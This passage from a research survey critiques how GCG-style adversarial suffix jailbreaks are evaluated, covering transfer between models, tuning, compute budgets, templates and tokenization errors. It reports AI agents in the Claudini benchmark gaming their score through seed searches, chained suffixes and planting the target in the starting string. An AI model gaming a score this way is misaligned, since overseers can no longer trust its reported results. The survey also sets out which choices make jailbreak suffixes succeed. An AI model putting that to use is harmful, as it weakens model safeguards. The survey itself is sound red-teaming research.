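These findings suggest that transfer should be low when the target has strong refusal activity or when the search produced a suffix with little push. The results by target in *AnchorRep* fit this well. Suffixes from Qwen-1.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B worked on 47%, 41% and 23% of requests to Mistral, but on only 5%, 2% and 1% of requests to Llama-3-8B. Llama-3's own suffixes worked on 5% of requests to Llama-3 and 31% of requests to Mistral. A target that resists direct attack will also resist most transferred suffixes, whatever the surrogate, as Meade and colleagues found for Gemma-7B. Applying the refusal measurements here requires a small extrapolation, because Ball and colleagues compared requests within a model, not refusal activity between models.

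One-way transfer could also occur because some models resist suffixes more than others. A suffix that barely overcomes a less resistant model's refusal may fail on a more resistant one, while a suffix that works on the more resistant model transfers more easily to the other.

Similarity poorly predicts transfer between the 7B and 13B Llama-2 chat models. They come from the same family, but in Meade and colleagues' tests, suffixes from either model did not transfer to the other. The 13B suffixes may have failed on the 7B model because they were weak, since they hardly worked on the 13B model itself. Weakness can't explain why the 7B suffixes failed on the 13B model, because they had worked on half of their training requests on average.

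A newer test does fit the family pattern. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses GCG to hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Universal strings optimised on Qwen3-4B succeeded 47.5% of the time on that model, 36.0% on Qwen3-32B, 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the commercial models may have better defences, so here too it is hard to tell whether the lower success rates come from the change of family or from greater resistance.

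The prediction for request sets is that suffixes will work less often on blatantly harmful requests than on borderline ones, and that resemblance to the requests used in the search will matter little. The second part fits the results of Meade and colleagues, whose suffixes worked on hate speech that the search hadn't covered. The first part is harder to check. In *AnchorRep*, transfer to Mistral was 36% on AdvBench and 11.8% on HarmBench, but the HarmBench test used 5 surrogates instead of 20, and the success rates don't show which set activates refusal more strongly.

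Success rates also don't show whether a failed suffix had no effect on the target's refusal activity or lowered it too little. Meade and colleagues' targets were all open models, so someone could run the 63 suffixes through them and measure how much each one lowers refusal activity. This would take far less computation than the original searches, and would test the explanation on models and suffixes that weren't used to develop it.

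### When the target's weights are private

Researchers outside OpenAI and Anthropic cannot make these measurements on GPT-4 or Claude, because computing a refusal direction, an attention score or a neighbour list requires the target's activations, and therefore its weights. They can measure a suffix's push on the surrogate, but the suffix may affect the target differently, and explaining a failed transfer requires knowing that difference.

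Some related methods need only the target's replies. Angell and colleagues' method trains a surrogate using the target's answers to harmless prompts, although checking that the two models have become more similar would again require the target's weights. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compares models by their responses and uses results from models already tested to predict how susceptible a new one will be to jailbreaks. This could work through an ordinary paid interface, but it estimates general susceptibility, not whether a particular suffix will suppress the model's refusal.

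## Experiments that change the search settings and the compute budget

A suffix may also fail because the search that produced it was weak, and better settings are sometimes enough to fix the search. This complicates claims about new attacks, because researchers have had time to tune their own method but often compare it with GCG at its default settings. Two benchmarks from 2026 give many published methods the same task and compute budget, which helps show how much of a reported gain can come from settings.

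### Tuning the older methods

In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) tested 33 published methods on the same task, which was to find a 15-token string that makes a model output ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. The string is the model's entire input, so there is no harmful request, and each attack can use up to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOPs. Random tokens have no meaning for a method to exploit, so the task measures only how well each method lowers the token-forcing loss. The team also removed most parts of the methods designed specifically for jailbreaking, such as terms that discourage refusals, so a method that did badly here may still work well as a jailbreak.

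They then tuned the 25 best methods on Qwen-2.5-7B with Optuna, a program that uses the results of earlier trials to choose which settings to try next. Each method got 100 trials. The strongest method at default settings was I-GCG+LSGM, which rescales the gradients inside the model. (It is a different method from the I-GCG in the surrogate experiments.) Tuning cut its loss on the training targets from 3.78 to 1.70, but on new targets the loss fell only from 4.02 to 2.45. If these are averages per token, as the paper's pseudocode suggests, the typical probability of a token in a new target rose from 1.8% to 8.6%.

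The gap between training targets and new ones grew from 0.24 to 0.75 because the settings overfit the training targets. Optuna favours whichever settings give the lowest training loss, including ones that suit only those targets or did well by chance. The same selection effect makes a suffix fit its surrogate too closely.

About three quarters of the improvement on Qwen carried over to new targets, but almost none carried over to other models. The next table gives the loss on new targets before and after tuning on Qwen, for six of the 12 tuned methods that the team tested on all five models. MAC adds momentum to GCG by averaging gradients over several steps. TAO prioritizes swaps that closely follow the gradient's direction, and ADC starts with blends of tokens and gradually turns them into single tokens.

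| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mean of four other models | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG+LSGM | 4.05 → 2.47 | 3.02 → 3.10 | 3.23 → 2.97 |
| I-GCG | 4.04 → 2.24 | 3.27 → 2.58 | 3.43 → 2.51 |
| MAC | 6.18 → 4.36 | 3.27 → 2.33 | 3.85 → 2.74 |
| GCG | 7.62 → 5.32 | 3.63 → 2.75 | 4.43 → 3.26 |
| TAO | 5.16 → 5.55 | 2.79 → 2.94 | 3.26 → 3.46 |
| ADC | 8.62 → 5.24 | 3.43 → 6.23 | 4.47 → 6.03 |

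Tuning the settings on Qwen improved plain GCG on every model but made TAO slightly worse, even on Qwen. ADC improved a lot on Qwen but got worse on each of the other four models, so settings that work well on one model can make an attack worse on another.

Tuning also reversed the ranking of TAO and GCG. TAO, a 2026 method, clearly beats GCG at default settings, but GCG did better after both were tuned with the same number of trials. Tuned GCG also equals or beats every other method's default result except that of I-GCG+LSGM, so a paper could have presented GCG with new settings as a strong new attack. The comparison may be unfair to TAO, because the version tested lacks the special loss that TAO uses for jailbreaking. Loss values also vary a good deal between targets, with standard deviations often above 1.

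Panfilov and colleagues warn that comparisons with untuned defaults can make a contribution look more novel than it is. They ask researchers either to tune the baselines or to give their own method the same tuning.

*Claudini* mainly studies AI agents that write new attack algorithms. The agents mostly recombined published ideas, and most of their versions changed only the settings. Their best versions had an average loss of 1.85 on new targets, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method. But on Llama-2-7B, which the agent had used during development, one of these versions had a loss of 4.49, worse than untuned GCG's 4.15.

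### Searching over seeds

In a separate run on a single training request, an agent made genuine improvements for about 95 versions and then began exploiting the score. It tried many random seeds, kept the best one and tuned the settings around it. Searching over seeds lowered the best training loss from 1.19 to 0.60. The agent then started each run from the previous run's final suffix, which reduced the loss to 0.03. These tricks did not help on held-out requests.

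There is no particular reason to expect a seed that was lucky for one request to be lucky for another. Reusing suffixes also understates the compute used, because the last run in a chain of 50 benefits from the 49 before it but only its own compute is counted. People can make the same error less deliberately by rerunning an attack that gave a disappointing result and counting only the final run. An attacker is free to try many seeds, but the compute used for the attack then includes all the runs.

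Held-out targets don't reveal every shortcut. Another agent, based on GPT-5.5, put the target itself into the starting string, which was possible because the string was longer than the target. This version's loss on new targets was 0.04, the lowest of any version tested on Qwen. Panfilov and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because it exploited the task without improving the search. A comparison of search methods therefore needs to control the starting string as well as the amount of compute.

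### Fourteen methods with equal compute

Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 search methods on four open models, using 15 harmful requests and three seeds, so each method had 180 runs. Each run could use up to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOPs, roughly the amount one default GCG run uses. The loss, the target responses and the suffix length of 20 tokens were the same throughout.

For each combination of model, request and seed, the study ranked the methods from 1 (lowest loss) to 14, then averaged each method's ranks. Ranking keeps a few very hard requests from dominating the result, but it discards the size of each difference, so a loss lower by 0.01 counts as much as one lower by 2.

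Mean ranks differ somewhat by chance. The Nemenyi test gives a critical difference, the gap that two mean ranks must exceed to count as significantly different:

$$\text{CD} = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of methods, $N$ is the number of combinations, and $q$ adjusts for the number of pairs compared. With $k = 14$, $N = 180$ and $q \approx 3.35$ (for a 5% significance level), the critical difference is 1.48.

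PAL had a mean rank of about 3, MAC 3.5, GCG 4.5 and RAL 5. PAL's lead over GCG is just large enough to be significant, but MAC's lead over GCG and GCG's lead over RAL are not. The methods in those last two pairs may still differ in performance, but the benchmark can't distinguish them.

Even PAL's lead is less certain than it appears from the test, which assumes that all 180 combinations are independent. Each group of three seeds shares a model and a request. Counting only the 60 pairs of model and request would give a critical difference of 2.56, well above PAL's lead. The appropriate value probably lies between that and the value for 180 combinations. When Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the comparison on another task, planting passages for a search system to retrieve, PAL again came first (2.31) and GCG third (3.14), but the gap between them was smaller than the critical difference of 2.03.

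RAL's result is surprising because RAL doesn't use gradients. It is a version of PAL that puts random numbers where the gradient would be, so it tries random swaps and keeps the best. The likely explanation is how the methods spend their compute. For a model with $P$ parameters reading $n$ tokens, a forward pass costs about $2Pn$ FLOPs and a backward pass about $4Pn$. Computing a gradient therefore costs about as much as testing three candidates. Ignoring smaller differences between the methods, the same compute buys very different numbers of steps:

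| Method | Candidates per step | Uses gradients | Approximate steps for the cost of 500 GCG steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 512 | yes | 500 |
| MAC | 256 | yes | 990 |
| PAL | 128 | yes | 1,970 |
| RAL | 32 | no | 8,000 |

RAL gets about 16 times as many steps as GCG, which may make up for choosing its candidates at random. PAL gets about four times as many. It also changes GCG in other ways, but some of its lead may come from the smaller batch. The benchmark doesn't include a run of GCG with 128 candidates per step, which would test this.

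Ben-Tov and Sharif also combined PAL's search settings with MAC's momentum. When all 15 methods were ranked together, the hybrid had the best mean rank, 3.26, compared with 3.49 for PAL and 4.03 for MAC. These gaps are smaller than the critical difference of 1.60, so the three are statistically tied, and the mean ranks alone are not enough to call the hybrid a new best attack.

The benchmark mostly used settings from the original papers, and Ben-Tov and Sharif list the lack of per-model tuning as a limitation. In Panfilov and colleagues' tests, tuning lowered GCG's average loss by 1.17, twice the gap between GCG and MAC at their defaults. The ranking near the top could easily change if every method were tuned. It could also change with the task. GCG++, a related method from the paper that introduced PAL, did much worse than GCG on random targets, with an average loss of 6.83.

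### Changing the loss, the target response or the starting string

In a second experiment, Ben-Tov and Sharif separately tested parts of an attack that papers often change together. They started from a standard attack on Gemma-3-12B-it, with MAC as the search method, and changed one part at a time. Each version produced 45 suffixes, from 15 requests and three seeds. To measure how universal each suffix was, they appended it to 100 new requests and averaged a judge model's scores.

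Changing the loss made little difference. One alternative pushed the target tokens ahead of competing tokens by a fixed margin, and another left out target tokens that were already likely. Two others each added a term to the usual loss, one to increase attention to the suffix and one to push activations away from the refusal direction. Only the refusal term raised the median above the standard attack's, and only slightly.

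The attention term did not help here, although Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif had found that it made GCG suffixes more universal on three smaller models. When the search used ten requests at once, however, the term raised the median to about 1.5 times that of the standard attack. Its value evidently depends on other settings, and an experiment that changes only one setting at a time can miss this.

Changing the target response helped more. For each request, the researchers used as the target the first 20 tokens of the answer from an existing public copy of Gemma with the refusal direction removed. This multiplied the median by more than 1.5, and by about 2.9 when the search used ten requests. The result supports Yang and colleagues' argument that a stock opening such as "Sure, here is" hinders the search.

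Starting the search from a handwritten instruction to comply, instead of random tokens, more than doubled the median but made the results vary more between runs. The instruction was not tested without a search, so it is unclear how much the search added. This matters because a handwritten prompt template in the same experiment worked almost as well without optimization.

### Steps, stopping rules and budgets

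Most papers report an attack's success rate at one compute budget, usually the one that gives the highest rate within the compute available to the researchers. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in the published version of *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that this makes comparisons misleading. GCG appears to need a lot of compute because researchers usually run it for its full default number of steps, although it often succeeds much earlier. The paper recommends comparing attacks at the same budget or at the same success rate. If neither matches, a comparison means little unless one attack both uses less compute and succeeds more often.

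In one experiment, GCG ran for 250 steps, half the original number, on 100 HarmBench requests, with the current suffix tested after every step. By the end, the attack had succeeded on 91% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat and 77% of those to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A request counts as a success once any suffix has worked, so the curves of success against steps can never fall. The attacker gets up to 250 tries per request, which makes these rates hard to compare with those from studies that test only the final suffix.

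How much more compute one attack uses than another also depends on the unit. PAIR, in which one model rewrites prompts for another, needs at most 60 replies from the target, whereas GCG tests 256,000 candidates. By that count, GCG uses over 4,000 times as much compute. But PAIR's two models write replies of about 500 tokens, and each token takes a forward pass. Beyer and colleagues put PAIR's total at 60,000 passes, not counting the judge, so GCG uses only about four times as many. The gap grows again in FLOPs, because a pass that writes one more token can reuse earlier computation, while GCG has to process a new suffix for every candidate.

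Changing the compute budget can also reverse the ranking of two methods. In a hypothetical example, a beam search builds the suffix one token at a time and finishes after 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPs, while a gradient search starts more slowly but keeps improving. The gradient search then reaches a lower loss than the beam search only at larger budgets.

| Budget in FLOPs | Beam search | Gradient search | Lower loss |
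|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>16</sup> | 1.1 | 1.8 | Beam |
| 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 0.9 | 1.2 | Beam |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 0.9 | 0.7 | Gradient |
| 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 0.9 | 0.4 | Gradient |

A paper that used the second budget would recommend the beam search, while one that used the third would recommend the gradient search. Comparing the methods at equal success doesn't remove the problem, because the result depends on the loss at which suffixes start to work. The beam search reaches a loss of 1.0 first, but only the gradient search reaches 0.5.

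The comparison at the largest budget is also unfair because the beam search leaves most of its compute unused. It could run 15 times within that budget. If its final loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best of 15 runs would average about 0.55, close to the gradient search's 0.4. In their benchmark, Panfilov and colleagues restarted the beam-search method BEAST until it had used up its budget, while Ben-Tov and Sharif let it stop early in theirs.

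The invented curves follow a pattern that Ben-Tov and Sharif observed. Their beam-search methods ranked higher at small budgets, then levelled off. The ranking at 10<sup>17</sup> FLOPs had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking at the full budget. The correlation was 0.91 at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPs and 0.58 at 10<sup>16</sup>, though PAL still came first at 10<sup>16</sup>.

A budget of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPs allows only about 17 default GCG steps, or 8,500 candidates. Some published searches are about this size or smaller, including the diffusion-model attack with at most 3,840 candidates. Results from such small searches do not reliably predict which method would perform best with a normal budget. BOSS split 500 steps among several searches and showed that how a method divides its steps also matters.

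Stopping rules also affect running time. If a search ends as soon as it succeeds, its running time depends on how hard the target is. The average time then reflects both the time per step and the number of steps needed, so it is hard to interpret without the success curve.

### Suffix length

Longer suffixes give the search more positions to change, but each forward pass takes more compute. *Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) tested suffixes of 20 and 30 tokens on three models, with 250 steps and 50 AdvBench requests. It also tested a method that learns a weight for each position and removes tokens with low weights, restoring them if the loss rises. The table gives success rates in percent, judged by refusal phrases.

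| Target | GCG, 20 tokens | GCG, 30 tokens | With pruning, from 20 | With pruning, from 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 58 | 64 | 68 | 62 |
| Vicuna-7B | 98 | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 74 | 80 | 66 | 76 |

With plain GCG, the longer suffix did better on all three models, but by at most three requests out of 50. With pruning, it did better on one model, worse on another and the same on the third. Increasing the length from 20 to 30 tokens may have an effect, but this test is too small to establish one. Nurlanov and colleagues saw clearer effects over a wider range of lengths, and these depended on whether the suffix had to transfer.

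Mu and colleagues conclude that some suffix tokens are redundant. Their pruning method removed an average of 4.1% of the tokens from 20-token suffixes and 7.5% from 30-token ones, or roughly one and two tokens. They argue that pruning didn't reduce the success rate, citing the overlap between the confidence intervals with and without it. For Llama-2-13B-Chat at 20 tokens, the intervals are 61.8–86.2% without pruning and 52.9–79.1% with it. Overlap between intervals this wide is weak evidence that pruning is harmless. If the two sets of runs are independent, the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 26 percentage points to a gain of 10.

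Pruning also reduced the average running time by about 17%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat with 20 tokens, the time fell by 29% although the suffix became only 5.8% shorter, so shorter inputs can't explain most of that reduction. The searches appear to have stopped on success, since plain GCG took 1,097 seconds on Llama-2-7B-Chat but only 74 on Vicuna-7B, a model of the same size. Pruning may therefore have helped the searches reach a working suffix in fewer steps. If so, some of the reduction could be due to chance, and the paper reports no variation in running times between seeds.

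Panfilov and colleagues included Mask-GCG in their benchmark, with pruning switched off to keep the suffix length fixed. At default settings, its average loss was 5.62, worse than GCG's 4.43. Nearly all of the gap came from Gemma-7B, and Mask-GCG did better than GCG on Qwen and Llama-2-7B. An average over a few models can make a method look poor overall when it did very badly on only one of them.

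### Temperature and model size

GCG always continues from the best candidate in the batch, so it can get stuck with a suffix that no single swap improves. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, tried to avoid this with T-GCG, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate. If a candidate's loss is $\Delta$ above the lowest in the batch, T-GCG chooses it with a probability proportional to

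$$e^{-\Delta/T_2}, \qquad T_2 = \alpha \times \text{loss}$$

The temperature $T_2$ controls how randomly the search chooses among candidates, and is separate from the temperature used to generate replies. At a loss of 2.0 and $\alpha = 0.005$, $T_2$ is 0.01, and a candidate whose loss is 0.01 higher than the best candidate's is 37% as likely to be chosen as the best. Doubling $\alpha$ raises this to 61%. T-GCG also uses a temperature to draw tokens for the shortlist, and that temperature falls during the search.

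The team tested two values of $\alpha$ on Llama-3.2-1B, using AdvBench requests and ten seeds. The numbers are success rates in percent, with standard deviations.

| Method | Judged by refusal phrases | Judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 68.7 ± 5.1 | 39.9 ± 3.2 |
| T-GCG, α = 0.005 | 73.6 ± 4.8 | 37.8 ± 5.3 |
| T-GCG, α = 0.01 | 66.9 ± 3.6 | 31.8 ± 3.8 |

Changing $\alpha$ moved the results by six or seven points. That is more than the gap between GCG and the better version of T-GCG, which scored 4.9 points higher than GCG under one judge and 2.1 points lower under the other. Tan and colleagues therefore call the results preliminary. It is also unclear how close the GCG baseline was to standard GCG, because the set-up description makes temperature-weighted token sampling the default.

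With its default settings, T-GCG had an average loss of 9.95 on Panfilov and colleagues' random targets, more than twice GCG's. This may be because $T_2$ rises with the loss, so on a hard task the search becomes more random while the loss is still high. The team also tuned T-GCG but did not run the tuned version on new targets, because it was not among the 12 best.

Tan and colleagues also ran GCG on three models of different sizes. With GPT-4o as the judge, the attack succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% for Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. They suggest that the attack works less often on larger models because their losses are harder to optimize.

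Three models are too few to establish that size explains the difference in success rates, especially since they come from three developers with different safety training. GPT-OSS-20B also reasons before it answers, which the other two do not. The searches were also small, with 200 steps of 100 candidates, or less than 8% of the original GCG search. A larger or better-defended model may need a longer search, so a 4% success rate after a short one is weak evidence of how a full run would perform.

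By contrast, Mu and colleagues found that GCG succeeded more often on the larger of two models that share a developer and a training method. With 20-token suffixes, it succeeded on 37 of 50 requests for Llama-2-13B-Chat but only 29 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Meade and colleagues had called the same 13B model extremely hard to jailbreak, but they were searching for universal suffixes and used a stricter judge.

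Equal compute doesn't isolate the effect of model size either, because a forward pass takes less compute on a smaller model. In Panfilov and colleagues' benchmark, the fixed budget allowed several times as many GCG steps on Gemma-2-2B as on Gemma-7B. GCG's default loss was 1.78 on the smaller model and 5.04 on the larger one, and some of that difference may come from the extra steps. To test the effect of size, researchers would need to attack several models from one family and record loss and success throughout each search. They could then compare the models both after the same number of steps and after the same amount of compute.

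## Effects of code, templates and tokenization on attack success

Two teams can use the same search settings and still run different attacks, because their software may wrap the request in different control tokens, store the model's weights at a different precision or discard different candidates. Papers often omit these details, and a mistake in one of them rarely stops the program. Usually the only symptom is a success rate that is too high or too low.

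### Six versions of one attack

Beyer and colleagues tested six versions of GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, any of which a careful researcher might have chosen, and measured a 77% success rate for one of them. All six used the same 100 HarmBench requests and ran for 250 steps with 512 candidates per step. A request counted as a success if the suffix from any step worked.

The chat template came from either Meta or Hugging Face, whose Transformers library is the usual software for loading open models. The token filter discards candidates that a user could not enter as text. BF16 stores each weight in 16 bits, while Int8, a form of quantization, rounds them to 8-bit integers to save memory.

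| Chat template | Token filter | Number format | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Strict | BF16 | 85 |
| Meta | Gray Swan AI's | BF16 | 78 |
| Meta | Strict | BF16 | 77 |
| Meta | Non-ASCII characters allowed | BF16 | 73 |
| Meta | Strict | Int8 | 71 |
| No system message | Strict | BF16 | 47 |

The paper's text says the 8-bit model scored 14 points lower, but this is relative to the Hugging Face row, which also uses a different template. The BF16 version, which is otherwise identical to the 8-bit one, reached 77%, so quantization accounts for at most 6 of the 14 points. The text also says the 85% version used the original GCG filter, while the table lists the strict one. This discrepancy matters little, because under Meta's template, switching between the strict filter and Gray Swan AI's changed the result by one request.

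With 100 requests per version, two rates near 77% must differ by more than about 12 points to exceed ordinary sampling noise. The 30-point drop without a system message far exceeds that threshold. The 14-point gap between the Hugging Face and 8-bit versions slightly exceeds it, but this is the largest of the ten pairwise gaps among the five versions with a system message. If all five had the same true success rate, the best and worst would still differ by at least 14 points roughly one time in eight by chance. The 6-point effect of quantization and the 8-point effect of the template are well within the noise.

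This calculation treats the versions as separate samples, although they all used the same requests. Results for individual requests could therefore reveal smaller effects. The 8-point gap in the published percentages could mean that the attack succeeded on eight requests only with the Hugging Face template and on none only with Meta's, which would be strong evidence of a difference. It could also mean that those counts were 20 and 12, which would be weak evidence.

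### System messages and templates

The drop to 47% is surprising because people usually add system messages to make a model safer. In *Bag of Tricks*, Xu, Liu and Liu (2024) tested system messages meant for safety on five open models, using two attacks that don't need gradients: AutoDAN, which recombines and mutates handwritten jailbreaks, and PAIR. They also compared each model's own chat template with a generic one. The table gives attack success rates in percent before and after each change.

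| Target | AutoDAN, adding a safety message | PAIR, adding a safety message | AutoDAN, generic → own template | PAIR, generic → own template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 28 → 0 | 16 → 0 | 46 → 28 | 12 → 16 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 68 → 14 | 26 → 8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 90 → 64 | 68 → 32 | 80 → 90 | 80 → 68 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 88 → 60 | 42 → 26 | 82 → 84 | 58 → 44 |
| Mistral-7B | 90 → 82 | 88 → 60 | 74 → 86 | 80 → 86 |

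The safety message lowered success in all ten comparisons, but the template's effect was much less consistent. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model's own template makes it more robust, but using it lowered success in only five of the ten comparisons and raised it in the other five. Most of these changes are small, given that each rate appears to come from 50 requests (every rate is a multiple of 2%). The exception is AutoDAN on Llama-3-8B, where success was 14% with the model's own template and 68% with the generic one, so using the generic template by mistake would make a fairly resistant model look easy to attack.

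Differences in system message content probably explain part of the conflict with the Llama-3.1 result. Xu and colleagues used a reminder to avoid harmful content, but a default system message may not mention safety. Arditi and colleagues note that Llama 2's default message has explicit rules about harmful content, while Qwen's is minimal. After they removed the refusal direction from both models, adding each model's default message restored many of Llama 2's refusals but had little effect on Qwen. Giving Qwen the Llama 2 message didn't restore its refusals either, so the models also differ in how closely they follow system messages.

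Llama 2's default system message is ambiguous. Meta withdrew the original message because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) includes it in every test because it makes the model harder to attack. Beyer and colleagues follow the newer recommendation and leave it out of their Llama 2 experiment. Both choices are defensible, but the two papers' success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat don't measure the same thing.

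Template errors can be as small as one character. Lin, Brown and colleagues found that adding one space to the end of the input made most of the open models they tested produce harmful answers. The position of the space may matter, because Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif showed that GCG suffixes act mainly through the template tokens just before the reply. A missing or extra character there changes the part of the input the attack depends on.

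Researchers can introduce such errors without writing any template code. *AdversariaLLM* lists problems in models loaded through Hugging Face, including templates that differ from the developer's, wrong end-of-turn tokens and incorrect limits on input length.

### An invisible token at the start of the reply

The best-documented error of this kind is omitting the space token that Llama 2 generates at the start of every reply. Even with the correct chat template, the tokenizer does not add this token when converting the target response into token IDs, so the attack code has to insert it.

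Suppose the code leaves it out, so that the target starts directly with "Sure". Suppose also that the model gives the space token a probability of 99.9% at the first position and that, with a good suffix in place, it would then write "Sure" with a probability of 90%. With the correct target, these two tokens add very little to the token-forcing loss:

$$-\log 0.999 - \log 0.9 \approx 0.11$$

The misaligned target puts "Sure" first, where it shares the remaining 0.1% of the probability with every other token. This adds at least $-\log 0.001 \approx 6.9$ to the loss, even though the suffix has already overcome the model's refusal. The search can reduce this penalty only by finding a suffix that disrupts the model's formatting, so it may select such a suffix over one that weakens refusal. Beyer and colleagues add that probability is much harder to move away from whitespace tokens than from ordinary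 text.

The software raises no error because the misaligned target is a valid sequence of tokens, and its loss is an ordinary number that falls as the search proceeds. When the researcher tests the finished suffix, the model writes its usual space token first, but the conversion back to text removes it, so the printed reply can match the target letter for letter. The mismatch shows up only if someone compares the token IDs of a real reply with those of the target.

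Beyer and colleagues' GCG searches on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on 91% of 100 requests with the correct target. With the space token missing, the success rate on the same requests was 63%. This 28-point gap is about five times its standard error, so sampling noise can't explain it. Searches with the correct target also soon reached less than half the loss of those without the space token. Some of that difference arises because the two versions score different token sequences, so final losses can't be compared across papers that treat the space differently.

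*AdversariaLLM*, from the same group, also reports an improvement of up to 28 points for GCG on Llama-2-7B. It describes the requests slightly differently and attributes the improvement to a wider set of tokenization fixes, but the two results appear to come from the same experiment, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

Other code can contain the same error. Gray Swan AI's implementation has an option to put a space before the target, but it is off by default, so the user has to know what each model expects. Meade and colleagues' best suffix for Llama-2-7B-Chat differed from the original result by about 24 points, a gap of similar size, but there is no evidence that they made this mistake.

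### Suffixes that nobody can type

GCG works with token IDs, but a user of a chat service can only send text, which the service then tokenizes. Many token sequences can spell the same text, and the tokenizer produces just one of them. *Say Anything but This* (2026) gives the example of a vocabulary that contains "Saturday" both with and without a leading space, so the version with the space can be either one token or a space token followed by the word. GCG can therefore find a token sequence that no typed message would produce.

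The standard safeguard converts each candidate suffix to text, tokenizes that text and discards the candidate if the token IDs have changed. This catches a suffix made of "Satur" and "day" if the tokenizer merges them into "Saturday", but it misses merges between the suffix and the text around it. For example, if the vocabulary has separate tokens for "sun", "flower" and "sunflower", the one-token suffix "flower" passes the check, but the tokenizer may merge it with the end of the request "Describe a sun" to form "sunflower".

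| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| The message as the search tested it | Describe · a · sun · flower |
| The suffix alone, written out and tokenized again | flower |
| The whole message, written out and tokenized again | Describe · a · sunflower |

The suffix passes the standard check because "flower" on its own comes back unchanged. In the full message, however, the last two tokens merge, so the model receives an input that the search never tested. Tokens can also merge at the other end of the suffix, where it meets the template.

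By default, Gray Swan AI's code processes everything before the suffix once and reuses the result for every candidate suffix. This common shortcut saves time, but it relies on the same faulty assumption that the tokens of the request don't change whatever follows them. Beyer and colleagues also found that the code's filter lets through some control tokens that developers had added to a tokenizer later.

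*AdversariaLLM* avoids the problem by tokenizing the whole conversation at once. Its developers compared this stricter filter with Gray Swan AI's on 750,000 candidates from 3,000 GCG runs. The stricter filter rejected 56.4% of the candidates, and Gray Swan AI's rejected 54.7%. The difference affected 94% of the runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that passed Gray Swan AI's filter were unreachable.

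The audit covers 250 candidates per run, but a default search of 250 steps draws 128,000, so the audit must have used a sample, perhaps one candidate per step. It also doesn't show how often a run's final suffix was unreachable, which matters more than whether an unreachable candidate appeared at some point.

Both filters rejected more than half of the candidates. If these shares are typical of a whole batch, a search that fills a batch of 512 candidates before filtering evaluates only about 230 of them per step. A paper with the same batch size may test about twice as many if its code filters candidates before filling the batch.

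Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, measured something close to the harm done by an unreachable token, using the base version of OLMo-2-7B, an open model. They split one token at a time into two in 20 ordinary sentences, without changing the text, and recorded the change in loss on a fixed continuation. Across 526 possible splits, the median change was an increase of 0.11, which makes the continuation about 10% less likely. The largest increase was 4.02, which makes it about 56 times less likely. A suffix whose tokens change at the boundary will therefore probably keep most of its effect, but will occasionally lose nearly all of it. Optimized suffixes may, however, be more fragile than ordinary sentences.

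In the same experiment, 39% of the splits made the continuation more likely, so a search that can use unreachable sequences can benefit from them. An attack called AdvTok leaves the text of a harmful request unchanged and searches only for a different way to split it into tokens. On the chat version of OLMo-2-7B, Wolf and colleagues measured a 40% success rate for AdvTok on 200 AdvBench requests. Typing the request would restore the normal tokens and the model's normal behaviour.

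Weak filtering therefore inflates the results of direct attacks, because some suffixes work only when the researcher's program feeds their token IDs straight to the model. It can also lower transfer rates, because attacks on commercial models must be sent as text, and any advantage from an unusual tokenization is lost when that text is tokenized again. The one-request difference between filters in the Llama-3.1 comparison suggests that the inflation is usually small. Entering each successful suffix as text and counting how many still work would be a firmer test.

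### The same input, different replies

Results can differ even when the code, template and seed are fixed. Researchers usually test suffixes with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. The same prompt can still produce different replies because computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects the result. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001.

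According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), fast software adds numbers in an order that depends on the size of the calculation, and therefore on how many requests it processes together. As a result, the same prompt can produce slightly different token probabilities in a batch than on its own. If the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, the difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different word. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by the company Thinking Machines Lab that identifies this dependence on batch size as a main reason most hosted models seem nondeterministic to users.

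The number format and the hardware have similar effects. Du, Khan and colleagues (*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, 2026) got different greedy replies from the same model and prompt on identical hardware when they switched between two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. In Gray Swan AI's documentation, the first example loads the model in FP16 and a later one loads it in BF16, so two people who copy different examples may see different replies to the same suffix. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. Greedy replies varied between them, but the variation almost disappeared in FP32, a 32-bit format.

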